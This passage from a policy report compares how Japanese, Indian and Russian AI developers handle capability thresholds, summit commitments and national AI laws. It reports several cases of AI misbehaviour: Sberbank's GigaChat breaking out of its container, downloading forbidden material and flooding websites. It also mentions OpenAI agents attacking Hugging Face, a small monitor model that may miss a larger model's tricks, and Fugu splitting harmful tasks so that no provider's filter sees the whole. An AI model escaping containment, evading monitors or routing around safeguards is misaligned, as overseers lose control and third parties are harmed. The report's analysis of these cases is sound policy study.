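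Other companies' frameworks don't fill this gap. The providers whose models Fugu calls may have tested and added filters to their own models, but none has tested the combination. If Fugu splits a harmful task into steps that look innocent, each provider sees only its own step. Fugu can also switch to another model when a provider restricts access. Sakana advertises this as protection against American export controls, which had recently cut off access to Anthropic's strongest models, but the same switch would work if a provider withdrew a model for crossing a safety threshold. Only Sakana can test the whole system. G42's presumption, which lets a developer skip in-depth tests when a model already cleared as safe performs better, wouldn't help Sakana because it claims to match the leaders.

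Sakana AI had not filed a Hiroshima report by October 2026, so it isn't simply following national guidance either. It does defer to the state on military use, an issue on which Anthropic had fallen out with the US government. In its defence policy, Sakana says that its products must not serve as a means for the autonomous use of lethal force, and that beyond this it "does not need to reinvent the wheel", because Japanese law already restricts what the armed forces may do. That reasoning works for defence, which is covered by detailed statutes, but Japan has no comparable law on dangerous model capabilities.

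By October 2026 none of the three companies appeared to have published a capability-threshold framework in Japanese or English.

### Why thresholds appeared where no law required them

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, a month before the G7 endorsed the Hiroshima code. No US law required it, but the United States did have soft law. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves. The list in the Hiroshima code is very similar, in places almost word for word. Neither the code nor the commitments contained a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the commitments within months, and METR notes that the companies that followed also published frameworks voluntarily.

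American and Japanese developers therefore started from much the same kind of guidance, and some of the Americans wrote thresholds anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all filed Hiroshima reports too, so taking part in the process doesn't stop a company from having a framework. Because weak law leaves the decision to the company, something about the company has to explain it.

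Soft law also doesn't explain why the Japanese reports contain so little about severe risks. A company that followed all of the Hiroshima code's recommendations would consider whether its model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, and write down its conclusion. Neither Preferred Networks nor NTT did so in 2025. They adopted the guidance on bias, privacy, security and quality, but left out weapons. The most likely reason is that they thought those risks didn't apply to their models or customers, which is consistent with the explanations based on distance from the frontier and enterprise focus.

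The customers are different. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at eleven of the first nineteen organisations to report, seven of them Japanese companies. They found that companies selling to other businesses often wrote their reports for clients, who use them when choosing a supplier. Fujitsu tells clients about a model's data, weaknesses and ethical risks during contract talks. Preferred Networks doesn't disclose test results unless a contract requires it. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), the OECD (2025) found the same division in the first round of reports, with smaller developers concentrating on specific risks and sharing information through contracts. A client buying a document-processing system wants to know whether it leaks data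 but gains little from a public promise about pathogens, so sales staff don't ask for one.

The staff who write these documents probably matter too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to handle the dangers of very capable AI, and people with that concern will propose thresholds without prompting. At Preferred Networks and NTT, the work belongs to quality, compliance and legal teams, which have written detailed rules to prevent defects, complaints and fines. At Sakana AI, researchers' concern about advanced AI hasn't been enough by itself. A company post on models that improve themselves warns that when a model judges its own work, "shared blind spots could allow mistakes to be accepted as progress". Several American frameworks cover this risk, but Sakana hasn't turned the warning into a rule about its own products.

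Lack of contact with evaluators is a weaker explanation for NTT than it first appears. Ema and colleagues report that NTT and NEC helped to shape the Hiroshima questionnaire alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SaferAI. SaferAI also helped G42 with its framework. NTT's staff had therefore worked on the same project as people who write and rate frameworks, although commenting on a questionnaire is very different from accepting help with a policy. There is no public record of anyone offering NTT that help or of NTT declining it.

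Companies may also dislike being compared. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly, and the researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part. Thresholds make this sort of comparison easy, because outsiders can see which of two companies has the looser limits. Ema and colleagues don't say who objected, but their interviewees included staff from Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google as well as Japanese companies, so the dislike may not be limited to Japan.

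Amending the AI Guidelines for Business would be a good test of how much soft law matters. If the ministries added a screening threshold, such as a score on an inexpensive biology benchmark above which a developer should test further, Preferred Networks would probably adopt it, because it already takes its definitions of risk from the guidelines. NTT could add the threshold to its checklist. Sakana's response would be harder to predict, because it makes the strongest claims of the three and shows the least attachment to the guidelines. A large customer or a serious misuse of Fugu-Cyber might prompt it to act sooner than a ministry could.

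## India: frontier commitments about usage data and languages

In February 2026 four Indian developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Sarvam and Soket AI are start-ups that train language models, Gnani.ai specialises in voice systems, and BharatGen is a publicly funded project run by Indian universities. The commitments cover how people use AI and how well it works in different languages. They contain no capability thresholds or halt conditions.

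Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the commitments on 19 February at the India AI Impact Summit. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) report in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, that thirteen companies signed. The foreign signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments and published capability thresholds, so a company can make both kinds of promise.

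### What the companies promised

The first promise is to publish statistics on how people use AI. The deadline is the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. A company removes identifying details from its usage records, sorts them into categories and publishes the totals, either itself or through an international project. In Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI*, Vaishnaw says governments need this evidence for their policies on jobs and skills.

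Such statistics are a poor way to find severe misuse. If a chatbot handles a billion conversations a month and someone is trying to make a pathogen in 200 of them, a table that sorts conversations into categories such as coding, translation and education would probably count those 200 under education. Usage data also covers only what people have already tried, whereas a capability test measures what the model could help someone do in the future.

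The second promise is to evaluate models in multiple languages and cultural settings, and to work with local researchers and governments on tests for under-represented languages. Most benchmarks are skewed towards English, as Mint's *AI Summit* points out, so a company can release a model without knowing how badly it works for Tamil speakers. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) credit years of research and advocacy for the promise and call it clear but non-binding. Each company chooses which models to test, in which languages and on which benchmarks.

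Language tests could also be used for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi. G42's framework already allows for testing a Hindi model in Hindi. Signatories choose their own benchmarks, so one could run a dangerous-capability test in an Indian language. The published clauses don't require this, and their stated aim is better performance for users.

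| Clause | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Whichever systems the company decides to prioritise |
| What the company examines | Severe risks | Economic use of AI; quality across languages and cultures |
| Level that triggers action | Thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable | None |
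| Duty if a model does badly | Add safeguards, or don't develop or deploy it | None, though companies "aspire to improve" performance |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, by February 2025 | Usage statistics, by the next summit |
| Who chooses the method | The company, which must explain its thresholds | The company |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Seoul commitments also had milder clauses. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists promises to protect model parameters, encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, research the risks to society and help with the world's greatest challenges. The New Delhi promises are similar in aim to the last two, but they include no equivalent of the Seoul clause under which a company would withhold a model.

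Progress reports could still lead Indian developers to address severe risk. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, companies are expected to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, which includes a question about how they define risk. Sarvam could answer by describing a test for dangerous capabilities, or it could list only bias and deepfakes.

### How the summits moved away from severe risk

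Singh and colleagues counted how often the declaration from each summit refers to AI safety.

| Summit | References to AI safety | Who endorsed the declaration | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU, including India and China | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | Ten countries and the EU | India, China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
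| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None of the major AI powers |

A word count is a crude measure. The New Delhi declaration has passages on "secure and trusted AI", and a summit working group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing AI systems in poorer countries. The biggest fall in the count also came in Paris, a year before India chaired the summit.

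Two groups had pushed for the change, for different reasons. The first wanted wider access. Vaishnaw said the commitments put India at the front of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Singh and colleagues argue that the companies building the most capable models had shaped the earlier agenda, and that rules written around their concerns could protect their lead. A country that mostly adopts AI has more urgent questions, such as whether a farmer can use it in his own language and who controls the processors. This is a serious objection to thresholds if they keep strong models from poorer countries. It is a weaker objection to asking an Indian developer to test its own model, because testing doesn't reduce the farmer's access.

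The second group wanted faster growth. In Paris, the American vice president called for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that European regulation could hold back innovation.

Britain declined to sign the Paris statement for opposite reasons, partly because the text did not go far enough on national security. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote that the emphasis on benefits in Paris raised questions about the future of the Seoul goals. A year later, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the word "safety" had disappeared. Singh and colleagues regard this as a success for India in reconciling rival approaches. The declaration was also easy to sign because it was voluntary and required little of its signatories.

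Governments continued to work on severe risk after the Paris summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and both kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the work had moved from joint declarations into national security agencies and the laboratories' own policies, where a developer in Bengaluru is less likely to come across it.

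### India's guidelines of November 2025

Three months before the summit, India's IT ministry published its own approach in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the engineering institute IIT Madras, wrote the document around seven principles. Under one of them, "Innovation over Restraint", the committee writes, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

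The committee lists six categories of risk, including loss of control over AI systems and threats to national security, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons. It also warns that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. None of its examples in the six categories involves biological or chemical weapons, which nearly every capability-threshold framework covers.

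The committee recommends safeguards for AI in use. Against loss of control, it proposes human review of critical decisions, audit trails and regular monitoring. For high-speed share trading, where a person can't react in time, it suggests automatic circuit breakers. A bank could install all of these without learning what else the model behind its trading system can do. This follows from the committee's general approach of governing applications through each sector's regulator and leaving "the underlying technology itself" alone. A capability threshold is a rule about the underlying technology, so it has no obvious place in this scheme.

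The committee also wants an Indian system for classifying risk, based on evidence of harm. It proposes a national database of AI incidents that organisations could report to without fear of penalties, and advises regulators to prioritise "real and present harm". An April 2025 paper from CeRAI, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, had already recommended basing risk categories on incidents in India. Its author, Amlan Mohanty, sat on the committee.

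This method suits deepfakes and biased recruitment, which happen often enough for a database to show a pattern. It can't work for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the database would have no entry until the attack had happened. Cohere's rule about observable risks has the same weakness, and a similar rule has become official advice in India.

Most of the committee's recommendations to industry are voluntary. It says developers should obey existing law, adopt codes and standards, handle complaints and publish reports on the risk of harm in India. It suggests that companies could include red-teaming results, and that the state could reward them with certificates or access to supervised test environments. It expects some measures to become mandatory as the industry matures. Its example of a voluntary commitment is the Hiroshima code rather than the newer Seoul commitments.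 The Hiroshima code covers weapons but sets no threshold.

In December 2025 the government denied that the guidelines permit unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). But the committee's examples of high-risk AI are applications in sensitive sectors such as health and finance, and it advises regulators to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless they are necessary.

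India does make binding rules when it considers a harm serious, as it did with deepfakes, which had victims in the country. Rules it announced in February 2026 require platforms to label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful material, including deepfakes, within three hours of a government or court order, Mint reports. A general preference for soft law therefore doesn't fully explain the absence of capability thresholds.

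### What the state asks in return for computing power

The state has unusual influence over some Indian developers because it pays part of the cost of training their models. By the end of August 2025 it was offering more than 38,000 GPUs, the processors used to train AI, at subsidised rates to start-ups, researchers and developers. According to Singh and colleagues, it set a target at the summit of 100,000 by the end of 2026.

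Four start-ups were receiving further help to build "sovereign" models, meaning models developed in India. According to *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the state covers up to 25% of a start-up's computing costs, providing 40% of that support as grants and 60% in exchange for equity.

These terms are all financial and include no test for dangerous capabilities, although individual contracts may go further. A government that supplies the processors and owns part of the company could easily make METR's cheap pre-frontier tests a condition of support. The committee already recommends giving developers computing power for safety testing, so it would only need to specify which tests to run and what should happen after a bad result.

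It is less clear who would design the tests. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark" (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). The lack of Indian benchmarks need not stop a developer from testing for biology and hacking risks, since a laboratory protocol is the same in India as in the United States and the foreign tests are public. India's own benchmarks would matter more for checking whether a model's safeguards still work in Marathi or Bengali.

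The state is also a customer. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026) reports that Sarvam signed a five-year agreement in October 2026 to design, develop and deploy AI for the armed forces, including for operations and decision support. Defence buyers have good reasons to demand reliability and security. They would probably ask what a model could do in the wrong hands only if someone in the ministry thought an Indian model was strong enough to be worth stealing.

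### What founders and officials say about catastrophic risk

After six American technology companies signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September 2026, the Press Trust of India, a news agency, asked Indian industry figures what India should do. Business Standard published their answers in *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). None proposed a capability threshold, and they disagreed about which dangers matter most.

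Ganesh Gopalan, the chief executive of Gnani.ai, was the only one from a company known to have signed in New Delhi. He said India's bigger concerns were deepfakes and cyberattacks on financial institutions, but did not assess his own company's models. He favoured self-regulation because he thought mandatory rules could stifle competition, and he wanted global frontier models to face the same rules as Indian ones. He described India as mainly at risk from AI and from falling behind in it, and said the country needs more than 100 frontier laboratories to avoid being "colonised".

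Most of the American frameworks have a cyber threshold, so they overlap with his worry about banks. A threshold at Gnani.ai would protect Indian banks only if the company's own models were good at hacking, while thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic already protect them. An Indian founder can therefore take cyberattacks seriously and still see no reason to write a framework.

Srikanth Velamakanni, who runs the AI company Fractal and chairs Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, ranked catastrophic harm first, ahead of deepfakes and fraud. His examples included biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. He called voluntary measures "necessary but woefully insufficient" and asked for binding rules on transparency, incident reporting and accountability.

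He also came close to the reasoning behind capability thresholds when he said companies should gather evidence that a system is safe faster than they give it freedom to act. But he wanted India's AI Safety Institute to test newly released models without certifying each one before release, whereas a developer with a capability-threshold framework tests its models before releasing them.

Amit Khanna, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, observed that India focuses more on applications than on major foundation models. He wanted an Indian commitment to making AI work reliably in local languages. He called misinformation, deepfakes and political manipulation "existential threats to India's social fabric", using the vocabulary of the Bletchley summit for different dangers.

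Officials had begun to talk about severe incidents by then. On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, mentioned Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. He said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails, in remarks reported by Ayush. He mainly asked that India join the safety talks that the United States and China had started. Earlier in the year, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, had said an additional law might be needed. Neither official said whether such rules should apply to the capabilities of Indian models.

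### Which explanations fit India

The host government's agenda best explains what the companies signed. The same six companies promised thresholds when Britain and South Korea asked for them, and usage statistics and language tests when India asked for those. But the companies had also changed a little. Anthropic loosened its promise to consider a pause in the same month as the New Delhi summit, so the leading developers may have been happy to sign a less demanding text whichever government was hosting.

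No Indian company signed in Seoul, but four signed in New Delhi as soon as their own government invited them, which gives some support to the invitation explanation. It is weak evidence that they would have accepted thresholds in 2024, because the New Delhi promises required little of them. Indian companies benefit from publishing their results in Indian languages, where they hope to beat American rivals. The Swiss government could test the invitation explanation in 2027 by asking the same four companies for a safety framework. If they sign and publish one, the lack of an invitation was probably the main obstacle, whereas if they answer that their models are too weak, the main obstacle was probably their distance from the frontier.

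Distance from the frontier is a plausible reason why Indian developers rarely adopt capability-threshold frameworks. Khanna and Gopalan both describe India as not yet building the strongest models, and under the Seoul definition a developer at that stage would not have had to run any tests. We can infer little about the Indian signatories' technical position from the word "frontier" in the title of the New Delhi commitments, since the government chose the title and the signatories include companies at very different levels. Distance from the frontier can't explain why the commitments omit thresholds, however, because the leading developers signed them too.

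The priority on access and languages explains what Indian developers work on, but it wouldn't prevent them from having a framework. Google and Microsoft promised language tests in New Delhi while keeping their thresholds, and a small developer has the resources to complete the first stage of METR's template. Indian officials and founders mostly talk as if severe risk were a problem in other countries' models. If that is their view, a developer could meet every request its government has made without knowing whether its own model is dangerous.

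## Russia: an ethics code outside the summit process

India endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, so its officials had heard the case for testing the strongest models for severe dangers. Russia did not endorse it, and no Russian company signed the Seoul commitments. Russia should therefore be a clear test of whether developers write capability thresholds only when an international forum asks them to. Two Russian companies train their own large models. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, develops GigaChat under its Sber brand, and the search company Yandex develops YandexGPT. Sber's executives have also spoken publicly about AI escaping human control, which may suggest how the company would have responded if a forum had asked it to adopt thresholds.

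### Russia at the four summits

| Summit | Russian government | Russian companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Not among the endorsers | No known part |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Did not adopt the Seoul Declaration | None among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | No record of an endorsement | No known part |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | None known among the thirteen signatories of the company commitments |

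The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the official list of attending countries, but it doesn't show whether the hosts kept Russia out or Russia stayed away. China signed at Bletchley, so rivalry with the West was not enough to exclude a country. But Britain had frozen Sberbank's assets in April 2022, weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the same government is very unlikely to have invited the bank to a summit the following year.

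Sanctions also cut Sber off from the help that other developers received. The United States blocked dealings with the bank in the same month as Britain. METR, which helped G42 draft its framework, is American, so it probably couldn't have done the same for Sber without a government licence.

ThePrint lists Russia among the first 88 countries and organisations to endorse the New Delhi summit's declaration, so Russia had no general objection to these summits. But the declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Russia has taken part in the summit process only once, at a summit where nobody was asking for thresholds.

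### What the ethics code obliges companies to do

Russian companies already had a common document by then, an ethics code that the AI Alliance, an industry association founded in 2019, adopted on 26 October 2021. Sber, Yandex, VK, MTS, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund signed it, along with other companies and research organisations. The AI Alliance reports that a first deputy chief of staff from the presidential administration and a deputy prime minister attended.

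Russia's *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* ("Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence") covers the ethical side of creating and using AI at every stage, but only where Russian law and technical regulations don't already apply. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* page describes it as non-binding, voluntary and limited to civil developments. Anthropic published the first capability-threshold framework almost two years after the code was signed, so the signatories had no such framework to choose instead.

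Like other ethics principles, the code does not require Sber to test GigaChat for dangerous capabilities or to withhold a model if the tests find them. The code would not cover a version built for the armed forces.

In 2025, 33 organisations from 22 countries joined the code at a forum in Russia, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025), and the Russian Foreign Ministry has hosted a meeting of the code's ethics committee. Russian developers therefore take part in an international process on AI conduct, which their own industry runs with the state's support. The promises asked of them do not cover capability thresholds.

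One other industry document may come closer to an if-then rule. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, said in April 2026 that the Alliance has a "white book" that analyses risk scenarios and proposes algorithms for responding to them, according to Amitel's *Сбербанк* (2026). But Vedyakhin didn't mention a test result that would trigger any of the responses, and he presented the book as the Alliance's work, not as a commitment by Sber.

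### Sber's threat model

Sber does publish a threat model for AI systems. The updated version, released in July 2026, lists 37 threats and 51 ways of carrying them out, according to CNews' *Сбербанк открыл доступ к собственной обновленной модели угроз для систем искусственного интеллекта* (2026). For each threat, it gives the possible consequences, the parts of the system involved and the stage of development at which the threat arises. It also sorts attackers by knowledge, technical means and access. Sber wrote it for developers, engineers and security staff, and other Russian organisations can use it free of charge.

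The listed consequences include leaked or corrupted data, stolen or compromised models, and AI agents that carry out illegitimate actions. These are mostly things that an attacker does to an AI system. If a criminal tampers with the data used to train a bank's chatbot, Sber's engineers can look up the threat and see who should deal with it. A security team has much less reason to consult the document when a criminal asks GigaChat for help breaking into another bank, because nothing has gone wrong with the system.

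The two kinds of danger overlap. A capability-threshold framework usually has rules against theft of the model's parameters, and Sber's document also covers compromised models. But under a framework such as G42's, the required protection rises as the model becomes more dangerous. CNews describes Sber's document as a threat model that engineers adapt to a system's architecture and operating conditions, with no score or ability that would oblige Sber to add safeguards or stop. Sber's security department, whose job is to protect the bank, wrote the document.

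There is much less evidence about Yandex, which Bikbov (2026), in *Искусственный, суверенный, свой*, calls the largest Russian developer of foundation models. Yandex signed the same code as Sber and belongs to the same Alliance, but that doesn't mean it shares the views expressed in Sber's documents or by Sber's executives.

### "Like any other bugs"

On 7 October 2026, an Indian official cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a reason for regulation. Two days later, Anton Frolov, the head of generative AI at Sberbank, told the state broadcaster's news service Vesti that American companies' public relations departments had manufactured the danger of such behaviour. He argued that saying a model is clever enough to deceive its creators is good advertising and helps companies justify their losses to investors (Nikolaev, 2026, *В Сбербанке уверены, что в США преувеличивают степень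 выхода ИИ за рамки*).

Frolov said GigaChat also breaks out of the container meant to isolate it, downloads things it shouldn't from the internet, and floods websites with requests. "Absolutely the same problems, but they are all manageable," he said, and he recommended treating them like any other software defects. Usually a smaller model watches the large one and blocks actions it shouldn't take, while a separate safety system stops answers that could harm the user.

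An engineer who treats an escape as a defect will look for its cause and fix it. This is useful work, and American developers also use one model to monitor another. But the engineer then carries on until the next defect appears, whereas a threshold requires deciding beforehand which escape would be serious enough to stop training. That decision matters more as the large model improves, because a small monitor may miss unfamiliar tricks. Frolov didn't name a point at which Sber would stop trusting the monitor.

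Frolov still doubted the thresholds even after incidents involving his company's own model. He didn't say when or where the incidents happened, so they may have been minor. He was also speaking to a state outlet, where blaming American companies is unlikely to get an executive into trouble, so his engineers may be more worried than he sounded.

His colleagues have been more cautious. Vedyakhin said that AI could escape control only if people themselves gave it the opportunity, but he also called keeping control of machines "in any state" a priority, and warned against an overly protective attitude that would hold back development. Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, has taken several positions in 2026:

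- In June he said that people sometimes discuss AI's risks more than they deserve, though they do need discussing. He blamed early regulation for Europe's fall out of the AI race, according to RB.ru's *ИИ — первая технология, «хакнувшая» мозг* (2026).
- In September he said no "monster" would replace human reason, and called it a big question whether anyone could build a system equal to the brain, as reported in Prime's *Греф назвал будущее ИИ в рациональном дополнении человека* (2026).
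- In October he called the pace of AI development probably one of the biggest challenges of the day. About two years earlier, he recalled, he had been anxious because he couldn't see where the limit was or what would be left for people to do. That is from Prime's *Греф назвал темпы развития ИИ одним из самых больших "вызовов"* (2026).

RTVI's *Греф назвал конкурентные преимущества людей перед ИИ* reports that Gref has also rejected giving AI full control over military decisions because today's systems are too immature. Sber's leaders do take some dangers seriously, but Gref's October worry was mostly about people's place in the economy, and his military rule limits what people may delegate to AI. Neither concern would lead him to ask whether GigaChat can help someone build a weapon.

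### The 2026 law

Russia now has an AI law. The digital development ministry opened a consultation on a draft in March 2026, and the parliament's two chambers approved a much-changed version on 8 and 17 July. The president signed it later that month, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Most of the law took effect on 1 September, and the rest takes effect on 1 March 2027.

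The law applies to "large foundation models", defined as models that perform many intellectual tasks at or above human level, serve as a basis for other software, and have at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The first condition resembles a capability threshold, but the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) mention no test for it in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. They give GigaChat and YandexGPT as examples alongside ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, so in their reading the definition doesn't separate frontier models from the rest.

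The size condition is easy to meet. Naver's reasoning model, which was well behind the leaders when it came out, has 32 times as many parameters as the Russian minimum. The law has no threshold for training computation, the measure that lawmakers in South Korea and the European Union chose. Parameters measure only a model's size, and a small model trained for a long time can be more capable than a larger one.

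Passing the billion mark brings few duties in any case. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the specific safety obligations fall only on developers of "sovereign" and "national" models. A sovereign model is entirely Russian, and its developer must be able to reproduce the whole training process. A national model may include foreign open-source components. From March 2027, developers of both must take measures to keep the model secure, write rules for operating it, and maintain documents for assessing whether it is safe to use. An inspector could use those documents to ask about biology or hacking, although the law doesn't list either.

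An earlier draft came closer to requiring that question. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026) reports that the draft would have required operators to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, and federal bodies to check the security of "trusted" models. Making a biological weapon is a crime, so a strict reading of the testing duty could have led to dangerous-capability tests. A presidential council on civil law criticised the draft, and the version that passed works mainly as an incentive for developers, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Legislators removed the provisions on trusted models, and neither Pepeliaev Group nor Thotahewage and Tarasenko mention a surviving duty to test for unlawful uses. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in September that the law introduces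 no bans, according to Feshchuk's *Зампред Григоренко* (2026).

The law has one rule that works like a threshold. To qualify as sovereign or national, a model must pass an official check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A model that fails can't have the status, its developer loses access to the state support reserved for these categories, and the government may bar the model from sensitive uses such as state information systems. Russian officials are evidently willing to make a developer's privileges depend on how its model behaves. But they built the check around values, and it will matter for weapons only if the government treats dangerous instructions as a breach of the law. As of July, the government had not yet written the procedure.

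### Safety as sovereignty

President Putin gave the reasoning behind this at Sber's AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026. He said Russia must set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its own foundation models. Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) reports that the purpose is to keep foreign values from influencing society. He warned of a foreign supplier pressing a "button" that stops everything, software that covertly serves someone else's interests, and models trained abroad that shape the minds of millions of users.

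Seen this way, a Russian-made model is safer because it is Russian. A capability threshold instead assumes that a developer's own model can be dangerous. Both can be true, and a state worried about foreign control of AI could still test whether GigaChat helps people make biological weapons. But a ministry with few AI specialists will first have them check where a model came from and what it tells people about Russia.

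Putin said that AI could multiply people's malicious intent as well as their abilities, and that specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of the surge in cyberattacks using AI, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF* (2026). He wanted to protect the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses without excessive bans, and to set rules on which actions AI agents may not take without a human. Such rules, like the human review that India's committee recommends, would do little about a person who deliberately uses a strong model to attack someone else.

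The government could still set a more specific rule. Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reports that a presidential commission, created in February, is to revise the national AI strategy and draw up an action plan. If safety requirements for Russian models include a hacking test, Sber would have a strong reason to run it to keep selling to the state.

### How far Russia supports the invitation explanation

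Russian developers have no known thresholds and received no known invitation to write them, which is consistent with the invitation explanation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Japan and India were both represented at Bletchley and their developers mostly wrote none either. Frolov's interview counts against the idea that Sber was only waiting to be asked. But he gave it in October 2026, after the sanctions and more than two years after Seoul, when Sber had no foreign partner to impress, so it doesn't show what the bank would have done with an invitation in 2024.

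Limited computing power explains why Russian models are weak better than it explains why their developers lack safety frameworks. Putin named electricity, power grids and complex components as bottlenecks, and Bikbov writes that large Russian models run on American chips that reach the country through parallel imports, without the manufacturer's consent. A developer in that position can reasonably believe that it is far from any threshold. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) also describes Russia as behind. G42 was behind the frontier too when it wrote its framework, but the document could reassure the American companies that supplied it. Sber gets its chips through intermediaries, who are unlikely to care whether it has a framework.

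State direction is hard to separate from Sber's own judgement. The Russian state owns just over half of the bank, Sber hosts the conference at which the president announces AI policy, and its employees also publish on how Russia should regulate the technology, as in Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*. The state could be influencing Sber, or Sber the state. Yandex would be a better test because the state doesn't own it in the same way, but its managers have made no statement comparable to Frolov's. No executive at either company appears to have said why it has no capability thresholds. The closest thing to a reason on record is the doubt Frolov expressed when answering a question about exaggerated danger.

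## National models built on foreign open weights

Russian law lets a "national" model include foreign open-source components, so a developer can qualify without training a model from scratch. Companies in Japan and India also take an open-weight model from another country, train it further on local data and release it under their own name. TrendForce, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that Japanese companies had built six of their ten highest-rated models on DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen.

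A company that builds a national model on foreign open weights can leave responsibility for dangerous capabilities to the original developer only if someone has tested the base model and the company's further training hasn't changed the results.

### Three derived models

Rakuten, a Japanese online shopping and telecoms group, released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026. According to its model card (Rakuten, 2026), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word), the same figures as DeepSeek-V3. The card credits "the best from the open-source community" without naming a base model. Users found DeepSeek V3 in the configuration file and complained, and Rakuten then added a notice with DeepSeek's copyright, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*, which relays Chinese media reports. The account rakuten-junliu, which uploaded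 a compressed copy, also lists the "DeepSeek-V3 architecture" in *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*. A developer can copy an architecture without using the trained parameters, but the copyright notice makes it very likely that Rakuten used both.

Rakuten trained the model further on its own Japanese and English data, and GENIAC, a Japanese government programme, paid part of the computing cost. Rakuten's announcement gives results for cultural knowledge, history, graduate-level reasoning, competition mathematics and following instructions, but neither the announcement nor the model card reports any safety tests. The card does warn that the model, like all large language models, may produce "biased, inaccurate, or unsafe outputs", and asks users to add safeguards before putting it into a product.

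Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503, according to its model card, *Sarvam-M*, and NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025). Sarvam AI first trained the model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It reports average gains over the base of 20% on Indian-language benchmarks, 21.6% in mathematics and 17.6% in programming, with no safety results alongside them. The word "Base" in the Mistral model's name normally means that the original developer hadn't trained it to hold a conversation or refuse requests. If so, Sarvam AI had to train the model to make most of its refusals.

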